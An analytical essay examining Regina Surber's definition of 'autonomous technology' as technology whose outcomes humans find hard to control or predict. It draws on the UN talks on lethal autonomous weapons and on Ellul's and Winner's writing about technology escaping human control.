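# Defining autonomous technology by outcomes that humans find hard to control

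## Automation, autonomy and the debate about weapons

"Autonomous technology" is a loose term for machines and software that run, in some sense, by themselves. Engineers apply it to self-driving cars and missile defences, and diplomats apply it to weapons that pick their own targets. Long before either group, philosophers used "autonomy" to describe a capacity of persons. No single meaning covers all these uses. But a civil servant, treaty delegate, company lawyer or someone else eventually has to define which technologies count, and those the definition leaves out tend to drop out of the discussion and then out of the rule.

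A land mine explodes under whoever steps on it, with no soldier present. If "autonomous" means "works without human intervention", then mines are autonomous weapons, armies have had such weapons for well over a century, and a ban on them would also ban mines. Most people in the debate want to discuss something newer, so they need a narrower definition.

Regina Surber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) collects the competing meanings of "autonomous" and draws attention to one that most drafters overlook, which calls a technology autonomous when it produces outcomes that humans find hard to control or to answer for. Surber wrote the paper as scientific adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which, according to its *About us* page, began in 2003 with Swiss government support and promotes peaceful uses of information technology. Understanding why she looked beyond weapons requires two older ideas,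 automation and human autonomy.

### The toaster and the person

Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed procedure without a human performing each step. A machine can do this with springs and levers, without a computer. Surber's example is a toaster. Someone pushes down a lever, the element heats the bread, a timer or heat sensor releases a catch, and a spring lifts the toast. A designer fixed every step in advance, and users can predict the result.

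Surber reports that some experts use "autonomous" for any result that a machine or program produces without human intervention. Under this operational definition, a toaster is autonomous, and autonomy is the same as automation. Others find that absurd and reserve the word for more complex systems. She also mentions land mines as a common example of a weapon that is merely automated.

Autonomy means something different when applied to people. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Surber distinguishes two human senses of it. One is personal autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself and follow one's own course in life. A woman who thinks it over and gives up a legal career to keep bees exercises personal autonomy. So does a man who plans a burglary, since the term in this sense implies no moral judgment. Both are responsible for the consequences, because nobody else made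 the choice for them.

Moral autonomy, usually traced to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, is the capacity to deliberate, to understand the moral law and to give that law to oneself. Someone exercises it when she keeps promises because she sees for herself why they bind, rather than obeying an outside rule only from fear of punishment. This kind of autonomy is tied even more closely to responsibility, because blame makes sense only for a being that could have recognised the law and acted on it. Surber adds that for Kant people are moral to the extent that they are autonomous. This should not be taken to mean that wrongdoers lack autonomy, which would excuse all of them, because responsibility depends on having the capacity, and a liar has it even while lying.

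A toaster has neither moral nor personal autonomy. If it burns the kitchen down, investigators look to the manufacturer or the user. Responsibility becomes more puzzling when engineers use the word "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour they cannot fully foresee, because the word leads people to expect that a self-governing agent is responsible for the result. Surber suspects that the moral sense has already misled people by encouraging discussion of robots that might behave ethically. She thinks the personal sense is closer to what engineers mean, because both concern who decides.

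### How weapons came to dominate the question

The diplomatic history starts with a 2013 human rights report by Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. It covered robots that could select a target and use lethal force. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* places the report just before the decision that started the diplomatic process. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems, and the CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.) France proposed the topic, and the convention's member states adopted it by consensus in November 2013, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014).

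The first Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, chaired by the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (UNODA, *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). The agenda (CCW, 2014) set aside the first morning for general debate and the afternoon for technical matters, starting with the difference between autonomy and automaticity. This is the toaster problem, and it remained unresolved. Two more years of informal meetings followed, then a formal Group of Governmental Experts from 2017 and eleven guiding principles in 2019. Yet UNODA's *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023) still begins by saying that there is no internationally agreed definition. It roughly describes the systems as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This description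 narrows the operational definition to two functions, and it is roughly what "autonomous" has meant in the Geneva talks.

States agreed on a text in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, though EJIL: Talk! asked in the title of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) whether the outcome was "Consensus Without Agreement". On 21 November 2026, the member states gave the expert group two more years to work out an international instrument. They left open whether it will be binding, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out.

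This forum deals only with weapons, and only in war, because of the treaty it works under. The convention dates from 1980 and came out of talks in the 1970s on reaffirming and developing international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight once an armed conflict is under way. Its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. The 2013 mandate tied the new topic to the convention's "objectives and purposes". In a United Nations transcript of a more recent committee session under the convention, the speaker still places its work within the "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict".

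Because the restriction is legal, delegates could not simply agree to ignore it, but it still has odd effects. Heyns had raised the matter as a human rights official, yet it went to a forum built on the law of war. The law of war normally permits a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, while human rights law generally permits a police officer in peacetime to use lethal force only to protect life. Surber (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter forerunner of the 2018 paper, argued from this difference that the Geneva approach was not legally comprehensive. Military equipment often reaches the police, so a weapon that passes the military test could be used where a stricter test applies. The 2018 paper identifies another omission, misuse by groups other than states, and cites the January 2018 attack by more than a dozen drones on Russian military facilities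 in Syria.

The complaint is somewhat overstated, because nothing in the mandate stops other bodies from acting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had already said in 2014 that the Human Rights Council and the Secretary-General could take up autonomous weapons in parallel, and Surber herself recommended that the council address police weapons. Her stronger point is about public attention. In a newspaper commentary published the same day as the paper, Surber (2018), in *Autonomous technology*, warned that public debate could die down too early because the matter would seem to be in good hands in Geneva.

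### What Surber wanted on the agenda

In February 2018 Surber named several uses that the Geneva talks left out. These uses are varied, and the evidence for them was already uneven.

Surber's paper discusses cyber operations first. A program that acts entirely inside computer networks can search for an adversary's weak points and respond faster than any human operator. Her example is MonsterMind, a program of the US National Security Agency that, according to press reports from 2014, could watch internet traffic for signs of an attack and block it automatically. Five UN expert groups had discussed cyber security since 2004 and had confirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. Surber objected that these groups and the weapons group worked almost entirely separately, although both dealt with the same underlying technology.

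On policing, she points to crowd control and hostage situations and names the company Desert Wolf as a developer. This is some of her weaker evidence. One of the reports she cites is about Indian police buying pepper-spray drones, but a drone that an officer steers from the ground is remote-controlled rather than autonomous. The legal concern about police adopting military systems does not depend on this example.

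She then turns from weapons to mass disinformation. Programs could write false news, flood online discussions and tailor falsehoods to each reader, so that people would lose any common reference point. She describes generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two neural networks against each other until one produces convincing fakes, and expects that courts might one day have to refuse video and voice recordings as evidence. Her claim that deceptive bots already outnumbered truthful ones is weakly supported, because it rests on a press interview with a single researcher.

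Automated profiling was much further along. Surveillance cameras in Moscow and in China already used face recognition in 2018. Surber feared the next step, in which software analysing large datasets would decide who counts as a likely criminal. Faulty sensors, gaps in the data and prejudices learned from past records would then affect who was treated as a suspect. She also takes up the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's argument that sorting a whole population by computed likelihood of crime reverses the presumption of innocence.

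The last item is the most speculative. Software linked to a health insurance system might use patients' records to determine who receives a treatment. Surber connects this with scarce resources and with the citizen-rating scheme China was then testing, and imagines the software and the scheme being used together to limit the population. She allows that this may be a dystopian idea. Her main source is an ethics paper about how *not* to use autonomous systems in a crisis, not a report that anyone was building such a system.

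In *Managing the risks and rewards of emerging technologies*, Surber (2019) later made the general objection that the weapons talks treat new technology as a matter of territorial state sovereignty, although the difficulties cross borders and do not fall on states alone.

Autonomous weapons already exist, at least in small numbers. AFP wrote in September 2026 that countries were already developing and using weapons able to select targets and apply force to them. ABC News reported in November that, according to activists, drones that strike independently had been used in a few conflict zones but not widely. Neither report covers the civilian uses. Software that fabricates text, voices and video is now in everyday use and can produce disinformation, but the claim that a campaign runs without people directing it needs its own evidence. So do claims about autonomous profiling and medical rationing,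 because the use of a face-recognition camera or a program that advises an insurer does not show that a system decides alone whom the police will stop or which treatment to refuse.

The list itself also poses a difficulty, because a person who orders a fake video from a program intervenes about as much as a person who pushes down a toaster's lever. Under the operational definition, either both machines are autonomous once they start or neither is, depending on whether the order counts as intervention. Surber is troubled by what happens afterwards, when the video spreads and nobody can call it back. If her examples belong together, it is because of their outcomes, so her proposal needs to be examined separately from the operational definition before anyone adopts it.

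A drafter first has to decide whether "hard to control" and "hard to answer for" are one condition or two, since much depends on the answer. The next decision is whether "autonomous" applies to a single machine, a process that includes people, or technology as a whole. Only then can the drafter choose among the rival criteria and find a way to measure the chosen one, because "hard" is too vague to apply until someone specifies how hard, and for whom. Testing the measure on real cases will show whether it classifies them sensibly. After that, the drafter can say who answers for an outcome and judge whether this sort of technology is good or bad. The legal text can be written only after these steps, although people usually ask for it at the start.

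## What the outcome definition says

Surber's 2018 paper states the outcome definition in several chapters and words it differently each time. "Hard to control" and "hard to answer for" are separate conditions, and the paper contains several more, so drafters who copy different sentences will cover different technologies.

The idea first appears in chapter 3, where Surber reports that some experts call an artefact autonomous when a human can hardly intervene in the process any more. On this view, the word describes a result for which people either cannot or do not want to bear responsibility. Later in the chapter she writes of outcomes for which humans "have a hard time taking control", and adds, without distinguishing the two, that people give away the capacity to decide. In chapter 6 she returns to responsibility and applies it to weapons. In the conclusion she calls "autonomy" a "proxy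 term", or stand-in, for the loss of both control and responsibility.

The idea of prediction comes from Surber's account of deep learning and does not appear in any of these sentences. In deep learning, software passes large amounts of data through many layers of simulated neurons and learns to recognise patterns. Surber writes that the outputs may surprise people because the system picks a course of action that no operator fixed, and because nobody can find the "trigger" inside the software that produced a particular output. Such systems may do things that are "unanticipated and ex post untraceable", meaning that nobody expected them or can explain them afterwards.

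The working outcome definition adds prediction to control, so a technology is autonomous when it produces outcomes that humans find hard to control or predict. The definition leaves out responsibility because people usually have to establish who could control or foresee an outcome before they can say who should answer for it.

Surber overstates when she says that humans cannot comprehend why deep learning produces the outcomes it does. She relies on an interview and a magazine article for this claim. Engineers can sometimes learn why a network misread a photograph, for instance by covering parts of the picture and seeing when the answer changes. The definition requires only the weaker claim that outcomes are often difficult to explain.

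### Four conditions that come apart

If the inability to intervene is enough to make a technology autonomous, then a time-locked bank vault and a lit firework are both autonomous. Once a bank manager sets the vault's lock at six in the evening, nobody, including her, can open the door before eight the next morning. Yet everyone knows what the lock will do, and the manager is responsible for having set it.

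Suppose a trainee is working his first night at a commercial greenhouse. He has a stop switch within reach, but nobody has told him which temperatures are dangerous, and the plants die. He could have intervened, but he cannot fairly bear the responsibility, which belongs to whoever left him there alone. Whether the phrase "cannot bear responsibility" applies therefore depends on which person the drafter means, and Surber writes only of "the human".

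The unwillingness to bear responsibility is a stranger test. Suppose a landlord uses a spreadsheet to work out rent increases, checks every figure and approves it. When the tenants complain, he tells them that the system set the rent. He controlled and foresaw the outcome, and he could answer for it, but he doesn't want to. If his unwillingness makes the spreadsheet autonomous, it stops being autonomous once he accepts responsibility, even though nobody has changed a formula. Unwillingness may explain why people like to call a machine autonomous, but a drafter can't use it to determine which machines are.

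Finally, a composer runs a program that writes a new tune every evening. She cannot predict the tune or explain afterwards why the program produced those notes. But she can edit the tune or throw it away, and she publishes it under her own name. The tune is unanticipated and untraceable, but she controls it and is responsible for it.

Surber tends to treat the loss of control as if it also removed responsibility. But people can be responsible for starting something they knew they could not stop, as the time lock shows. She comes close to saying this in 2018, when she points out that engineers and programmers decide to write software with the potential for autonomous behaviour. She goes further in an essay from December 2020, reprinted in *Ethical and Political Perspectives on Emerging Digital Technologies* (Surber, 2022). There she argues that nobody is responsible for a particular killing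 by an autonomous weapon, but that people are morally responsible for giving that responsibility away, because they chose to develop and use the weapon. This improves on the 2018 wording because it separates the attack from the decision that made the attack possible.

The essay is less convincing on prediction. Surber argues that a human cannot, by definition, know exactly how an autonomous weapon will behave, because the weapon starts the attack itself. But a thermostat also starts the boiler itself, and people can predict when it will. She accepts that people can program in certain target groups and time periods, so they may be able to predict the outcome in outline but not in detail. Whether that counts as "hard to predict" depends on how much the detail matters to the people involved.

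The phrase "giving control away" also needs care, because it describes an act, and people can find it hard to take control without having given any away. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly reach and then to reach them reliably. In the outcome definition, control means only the ability to bring about, change or stop one outcome in time, but two of their points still apply.

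Control requires sensing and deciding as well as intervening. An operator with a working stop button but no view of the machine has little control, so a test based only on whether someone can intervene would wrongly count her as in control. Control is also relative to who has it and at what level. Surber mentions self-driving cars for visually impaired people as a benefit of autonomous technology. A blind passenger cannot steer such a car, but she can get to work when she likes without waiting for a driver, so it would be odd to say she has given control away.

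Control also depends on timing. Dodig-Crnkovic writes in *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* that humans are becoming unable to monitor or intervene "in real time" as autonomous systems take on critical functions in transport, healthcare and finance. Surber's sentence about intervention is similar, but it lacks the phrase "in real time", which makes a difference. A trading program may place a mistaken order before anyone can react, leaving the traders no control over the order, but the exchange may still control the loss by cancelling the trade an hour later.

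### Where the idea came from

Surber attributes the idea to "some experts", but her footnote names only one, Dirk Helbing, who studies complex systems at ETH Zurich. She interviewed him on 9 February 2018 and published the paper twelve days later.

The definition does not appear in the shorter paper that Surber finished the previous November. There she wrote that people call weapons autonomous because the weapons interact with their environment over time, produce an output without human intervention and replace a human who used to make the decisions. She already worried that automated profiling would be uncontrollable, but she did not use this to define "autonomous". She had also already heard Helbing speak at a discussion in Zurich on 13 November 2017, and she cited him on a supposed duty not to create an invasive artificial species. So the outcome definition probably came from the February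 interview. The later paper includes no transcript of that interview, so readers cannot tell which words are Helbing's.

Helbing's own publications contain related ideas, mostly about networks. *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013) describes modern networks as systems that "we do not understand and cannot control well". One of its examples is a crowd disaster. As people press closer together, small accidental pushes pass from body to body and add up. Above a critical density, the combined pushes throw people off their feet, others fall on top of them, and some suffocate. Nobody means harm, and telling people to behave better would not prevent the disaster.

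Helbing's other example is the financial crisis. He quotes the British Academy's reply to the Queen, who had asked why nobody saw it coming. The academy said that everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly, but nobody saw how the separate risks added up. In a related conference abstract, *Global Hyper-Risks, and How to Respond*, Helbing lists pandemics and large-scale conflicts among the dangers that are hard to understand, predict and control, and adds that they may not need a trigger.

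These examples involve both control and prediction, as the outcome definition does, and neither the crowd nor the crisis depends on a machine that learns. Deep learning is therefore only one source of outcomes that are hard to control, and a definition that requires it will exclude the others.

The nearest published statement about machines is in Helbing (2015), *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*. Helbing finds it conceivable that robots will build smarter robots, and thinks it is only a matter of time before machines are smarter than people. He would rather see intelligence spread across many cooperating participants than concentrated in a few very powerful systems that people might be unable to control. These remarks express a worry about control but do not define "autonomous". Surber presents the idea as a claim experts make about usage, so Helbing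 may only have been describing how people use the word, not recommending that use.

### The argument from the word

Surber recommends the outcome definition. Her argument starts from personal autonomy and the responsibility that comes with it. She says people call machines autonomous because they want to suggest that the machines govern themselves. If a machine takes over a decision, the people who used to make that decision have given it away. Surber concludes that a technical definition that treats autonomy as a measurable property of the machine, perhaps with degrees, hides this because it leaves those people out. She would rather ask why anyone wants to give people less room to act responsibly.

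This was the paper's main point, judging by the announcement from the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology, which Surber had helped found. The announcement describes a change in how people relate to their own creations, which may stop being instruments as people gradually give away control and responsibility. The definition is meant to draw attention to that change.

There is little evidence for the argument as a claim about usage. One interview cannot establish how experts use a word, and diplomats use it differently. The usual Geneva description covers only what the weapon does. UN News (2023) quoted it from the heads of the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Al-Monitor (2026) repeated it. The people who give this description often worry about losing control, but that worry is not part of the meaning.

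The origin of a word doesn't settle how people should use it now. A "computer" was once a person who did calculations for a living. The word now refers to a machine, and no longer implies a person doing a job. Engineers could likewise borrow "autonomous" from philosophy without its implication of responsibility.

Even if Surber is right about usage, a drafter would still need a reason to adopt it. In chapter 5 she writes that autonomy "may be" a proxy term for giving control away, and by the conclusion it "can and should be regarded" as one. The chapters in between describe risks that give people reasons to worry about losing control, but they do not show that "autonomy" is the right name for the loss.

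The premise that a definition should make human choices visible would close the gap in the argument. Surber has a good reason for wanting this, since she fears that people will use "autonomy" as an excuse when a machine kills someone. But she also concedes that the risk of losing control is "independent of the term itself". If so, the choice of definition neither creates nor removes the risk. The disagreement is then about whether technical definitions lead delegates and engineers to overlook their own part. Someone could find out by asking them, but the paper offers no evidence of this kind.

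Surber makes a strong case against definitions that measure only the machine, but that is a reason for drafters to measure what people can still do with the machine, rather than to reject measurement. For example, the number of seconds in which an operator can still cancel a strike shows how much control people have left, while a score for the quality of the weapon's navigation software does not.

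Surber's advice about language also conflicts with the argument from the word "autonomy". She thinks that human words such as "intelligent" and "agent" lead people to overrate machines, and she recommends looking for replacements, including one for "autonomy". But the argument works only if "autonomy" keeps its human meaning, and that meaning tempts people to hold the machine responsible, which is the excuse Surber wants to prevent. The outcome definition is easier to defend without appealing to what autonomy means in people, because outcomes that nobody can stop or foresee are worth naming even if the name isn't "autonomy".

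### Harm that nobody can trace

In chapter 6, Surber draws a consequence from the definition that would greatly change what counts as a weapon. If autonomy describes results that people cannot or will not answer for, she reasons, any intentionally harmful use of a technology may count as an autonomous weapon when nobody can trace the harm to a human "trigger". A footnote again credits the interview with Helbing.

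The remark follows a passage on biotechnology, which includes a case that suggests why someone might want such a rule. Surber describes a germ that scientists might one day be able to design against a single person's genome. It would spread through a population with few or no symptoms but kill its target. The germ is nothing like a robot, so a definition written for drones would leave it out, even though the police might never learn who released it. Surber acknowledges that nobody had yet linked autonomous systems with such technologies.

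The word "intentionally" excludes accidents like the crowd disaster and the financial crisis, which is sensible in a definition of weapons. But if a use is intentional, a person caused it, so the harm can be untraceable only in the sense that investigators cannot find that person.

Suppose a gunman fires a rifle from a rooftop and escapes. The rifle is a technology, the harm is intentional, and nobody can trace it to him. On Surber's wording, the rifle may count as an autonomous weapon, at least until the police catch him, so whether a weapon is autonomous would depend on how well the police investigate. The same goes for poisoned chocolates sent anonymously.

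Part of the problem is that "trigger" refers to something inside the software in chapter 3 but to a person in chapter 6. A neural network may make it impossible to say why a drone dived at one truck and ignored another, even though a signed order shows who launched it. In the case of the rooftop gunman, people understand how the rifle works but can't find the person who fired it. Deep learning explains only the difficulty with the drone.

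So a definition based on untraceable harm covers too much. Every unsolved bombing could count as a use of an autonomous weapon, yet experts told Al-Monitor in August 2026 that there had so far been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the official definitions of states and international organisations and built their own from autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human control and purpose, which a drafter can check without knowing who was responsible for an attack.

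Surber wrote only that such harm "may be deemed" an autonomous weapon. She was adding cases to the category, so a drone that selects its own targets could still qualify in some other way. If a drafter made her remark the whole definition, that definition would exclude the drone whenever everyone knew which commander had launched it.

A narrower version of the definition covers the germ but not the rifle. It depends on whether the person who started the process could have steered it, stopped it or foreseen the result. The gunman chose his victim and could have stopped at any point before he fired. Someone who releases the germ cannot call it back, or be sure whom else it will harm as it passes through thousands of strangers. This version follows from "hard to control or predict", and it classifies each case the same way whether or not anyone is caught.

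### Misreadings

The outcome definition classifies a technology by how hard its outcomes are for humans to control, so two copies of the same drone can be classified differently. One crew may have a radio link and enough warning to call off an attack, while another is in a valley with no signal. Readers used to technical standards are likely to turn the definition into a list of machine features, which Surber warns against. She writes that autonomy in this sense is not a set of characteristics such as learning or running without outside power. A procurement officer who clears a product because its brochure doesn't say it "learns from data" is therefore using a different definition.

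In this definition, "hard to control" describes the situation of the people around the machine. It doesn't imply that the machine has a will of its own, since a landslide is also hard to control. Surber leaves open whether a machine can govern itself at all.

The phrase "cannot bear responsibility" describes how people use a word, though lawyers may misread it as a finding that nobody is liable. A manufacturer who quoted it in court would be making the excuse that Surber feared. It is also not her proposal for a treaty, since she advised the Geneva delegates against fixing a definition of autonomy.

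## Choosing what can be autonomous: a machine, a process or technology as a whole

If one of two identical drones can meet the outcome definition while the other does not, the definition must classify something larger than the drone, such as the drone together with its crew, their radio link and the time they have to act. Surber does not settle how much to include, because she writes variously of artefacts, systems and processes. A drafter who adopts the outcome definition therefore has to choose whether to apply it to a single device, a process that includes people and organisations, or technology as a whole.

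### Devices and the people around them

Most definitions of autonomous weapons are about devices. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, which Surber quotes in a footnote, defines them only by what they can do without an operator, as does the usual Geneva description. In her 2017 paper, Surber also wrote about single agents, which could be pure software or software built into a robot.

Lawyers have good reasons to apply the term "autonomous" to devices. A customs officer can inspect a device, a treaty can list banned models, and a manufacturer can find out before a sale whether the rules apply. But this works less well when the definition includes human control. Human Rights Watch, which Surber also quotes, counts even a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision is limited enough. An inspector would have to watch the crew at work to determine that, because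 examining the weapon wouldn't be enough.

The same thing happens outside weapons. Suppose two housing offices buy the same program for sorting applications. In one, a clerk reads every rejection before the letter goes out. In the other, the program sends the letters overnight, and families have lost their place in the queue by the time anyone looks. The outcome is hard to control only in the second office, but under a definition that applies to devices, the program is autonomous in both offices or in neither.

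If the definition applies to processes, the two offices can be classified differently. But the second office could change its classification by hiring a clerk, and the first by dismissing one, so the seller could never be sure how the use of its product would be classified. Even so, the classification would reflect what actually happens to the applicants.

Philosophers were calling technology as a whole autonomous decades before anyone drafted a definition for the Geneva talks. This sounds more extravagant than calling a machine or a process autonomous, but some of their observations are relevant to where a process begins and ends.

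### Ellul on technique

The central figure is the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose main book on the subject came out in 1954 and was translated into English as *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964). In it he wrote about "technique", meaning all the methods, in every field of activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient of their time. Technique includes filing systems as well as turbines.

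Ellul claimed that technique follows its own logic. One advance makes several others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for the car and the submarine. People in every trade are looking for improvements, so somebody will find the next one, and it hardly matters who. People adopt the more efficient of two methods, and Ellul denied that this is a real choice, since a machine could make the same comparison. He accepted that individuals make decisions, but thought that these make no difference to the direction of technique as a whole.

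The best evidence for this is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber thought that if neither Alexander Graham Bell nor Elisha Gray had produced the telephone in 1876, someone else would have done so within a year or two. In 1945, the physicist Werner Heisenberg and other captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima. Their colleague Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was distraught. Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special responsibility, because others would have discovered fission a few years later.

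These cases make it likely that someone would have invented the telephone, but they don't show that people had to string wires across every country, which Ellul also needed to show. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Investors, officials and customers influence whether an invention comes into widespread use, but Ellul treated invention and widespread use as if they were the same event.

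That criticism comes from the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who took Ellul more seriously than most critics. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner restated the claim as a conditional. Technique will keep expanding if people everywhere want innovations, if organised groups are looking for them, and if existing techniques supply parts to combine. This version does not rely on a mysterious force, and it would no longer hold if any condition failed.

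### Winner's account of technology out of control

Winner used "autonomous technology" as a label for every view on which technology has somehow escaped human control, and then asked how much truth there was in those views. He first had to deal with the word "technology", and warned that a word that can mean anything "threatens to mean nothing". In 1909 Webster's dictionary defined technology as the science of the industrial arts. By 1961 the definition had become the totality of means by which a people supplies itself with material goods, and everyday use was wider still.

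So he divided it into four parts. Apparatus means physical devices such as tools, machines and weapons. Technique, in his narrower sense, means skills, procedures and routines. Organisation means technical arrangements of people, including factories, armies and bureaucracies. A network is a large system that links people and apparatus across great distances. The housing office has the first three: a program, a procedure for rejecting applicants and a staff.

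Winner described several ways in which people lose control of what they build. The most obvious is that technology has unintended consequences. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area in the 1960s, and herders adopted the machines because they could then round up the reindeer in a single operation. They stopped spending the winter close to the animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and maintain the machines, sold their animals and gave up herding, and a highly equal society very quickly became unequal.

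Every herder could steer and stop his own snowmobile, and nobody chose the result. A definition of devices would find nothing autonomous here.

Winner added that people seldom try to prevent unintended consequences. They expect a new machine to do more than they planned and count on most of the extra effects being good. He called the result "technological drift".

Winner's next idea, the technological imperative, is that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. Anyone who wants the technology has to supply everything it needs, and everything those things need in turn. In his neatest example, there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them.

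Reverse adaptation happens when people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. Winner's example is a multiple-choice entrance examination in the United States. It did not measure writing, and an official of the testing organisation passed on teachers' warnings that schools would therefore stop valuing writing. Winner described five ways in which large organisations fit ends to means on a bigger scale. They take control of their markets, influence the agencies meant to regulate them, and look for new missions when the old ones run out, as NASA did after the moon landings. They also stimulate the needs they serve and announce threats or shortages that only their own growth can cure.

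These five patterns are the weakest evidence that anything is out of control. When an electricity company advertises appliances while warning of an energy crisis, its managers know what they are doing and are still in control, though the public may have lost it. Winner acknowledges that his "systems" include people who think and act, but someone drafting a definition has to specify whose control counts, which the term "the system" doesn't do.

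### A family buys a car

The car shows how these ideas fit together. Suppose a family lives in a town with shops in the centre and a tram, and buys its first car. The car is useless without fuel, repairs and decent roads. Winner lists these, along with manufacture, as things that must exist before cars can play a part in social life. The fuel needs refineries, which need tankers. The family didn't think about any of this when buying the car, but their purchase helps to pay for it.

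Other families buy cars too. A supermarket opens on the edge of town, where land is cheap and there is room to park. Shops in the centre close, the tram loses passengers, and after some years it stops running. These are unintended consequences, since the family had wanted to get about more easily. Now they want a second car, because a teenager without one can't reach a job or a friend's house, and they support a new bypass. In Winner's terms, this is reverse adaptation, because the general wish to move around has turned into a specific need for a car.

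The outcome definition gives a clear answer for individual devices. A family car is not autonomous, because the driver can steer it, stop it and predict what it will do.

Whether the outcome in the town is hard to control depends on the date. The council could have refused permission when the supermarket applied for it. Twenty years later, the centre is empty, thousands of people live along the bypass, and the council can do little except make small improvements. This happened without any machine in the town becoming more intelligent.

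If "autonomous" describes technology as a whole, the car was part of an autonomous technology, because no council or carmaker could have stopped cars from spreading across the industrial world. The same is true of electric light, tinned food and the telephone. This reading doesn't help anyone decide whether a self-driving car differs from the one the family bought, which is probably what the drafter was asked. It also makes regulation impossible, because a law can apply to a council or a carmaker but not to technology as a whole.

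### Are human choices a force of nature?

Many readers have the more basic complaint that talk of autonomous technology makes human decisions look like natural events. The industrial economist Seymour Melman made this complaint about weapons. People may be captives, he wrote, "but only of other men", and anyone who blames the weapons will stop looking for the officials who ordered them. In a notorious case of using technology as an excuse, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, spoke at Nuremberg about the dangers of unleashed technology. Winner reports that audiences were surprisingly willing to listen. Surber has the same worry about using the word "autonomy" for machines that kill.

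The complaint is fair against technological determinism. The strong form is the doctrine that a society's technology is the fundamental condition of everything else in it, and that technological change is the most important source of social change. Winner rejects it because nobody can isolate technology from climate, religion, markets and other possible causes, and because societies also shape their tools. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, a later essay on the political effects of technical design, he calls it naive to think that technology develops by an internal dynamic alone and then moulds society to fit.

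Historians of technology have used the bicycle to argue that people shape how a technology develops. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Autonomous Technology* recounts that a model with a large front wheel competed with the modern design in the nineteenth century. The modern design won because people came to see the bicycle as transport rather than sport, not because of any internal drive towards efficiency. The entry replies that Ellul's claim is about the whole technological system rather than single devices, and that this system can keep moving in one direction even though people shape each part.

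This reply is logically sound. In the crowd disaster Helbing describes, nobody controls the crush even though each person controls his own steps. But the reply makes the claim very hard to test, since a defender can dismiss the history of any particular device as irrelevant. Pelto's study is more persuasive because it concerns one region and one machine, so other researchers could check whether the herds shrank and who lost their animals.

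Winner argues that people still have the power to choose but have mostly failed to use it. He calls this "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", because societies sleepwalk into new technical arrangements without discussing them, as if the American founders had slept through the convention of 1787. He also compares it to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which the creature starts out gentle and disaster follows because its maker runs away and makes no provision for its life among people. Winner therefore wants technologies that non-experts can understand, that people can alter later, and that those affected have helped to plan. These proposals assume that people can influence technology. According to the encyclopedia entry, he held in a 1995 article that technology was only partly autonomous.

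A sleepwalker can wake up, which answers the charge of fatalism but creates a difficulty for anyone using the outcome definition. Winner concedes that people could have foreseen and limited many so-called unintended consequences, such as rising noise in cities. In that case, the city neglected noise that was not hard to predict or control. If neglect were enough to make a technology autonomous, a company could stop monitoring its own product and then cite the definition when something went wrong. So the drafter should ask what people could have done with reasonable effort, not what they did.

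Recognising what a technology is doing is not always enough to control it. A Skolt herder who saw what was coming could have refused to buy a snowmobile, but his neighbours' machines would still have changed the way the animals behaved. Acting together, the herders might have had some control in the first winter or two. Calling a technology "hard to control" therefore requires naming a group and a date. Otherwise, two people could disagree about the same snowmobiles and both be right, because they have different groups or dates in mind.

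### Keeping markets, ministries and rabbits out

The process is the best choice of the three, because it includes the people who have or lack control and is still small enough for someone to regulate. Unfortunately, many processes have outcomes that are hard to control. For example, prices collapse in a panic, ministries make decisions that no official wanted, and rabbits that settlers released in Australia spread across most of the continent.

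Winner's book makes the problem worse, because its examples show that "autonomous technology" would cover most of history if difficulty of control were all that mattered. Winner counts bureaucracies as technology, so a ministry with only clerks and paper could qualify. He also shows that the difficulty is much older than machines. The Athenian poet Solon warned that nobody can tell how an action will end once it has begun, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt thought this true of all human action. Even the technological imperative has parallels elsewhere, since having a child, as Winner says, also commits people to a great deal that they did not foresee.

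An obvious restriction is to require that a designed artefact be an essential cause of the outcome. An artefact here is an object, a program or an organism whose traits someone has engineered. This restriction excludes the rabbits, which nobody designed, and a panic in a village market where people trade by shouting. It includes the germ that Surber imagined, tailored to one person's genome.

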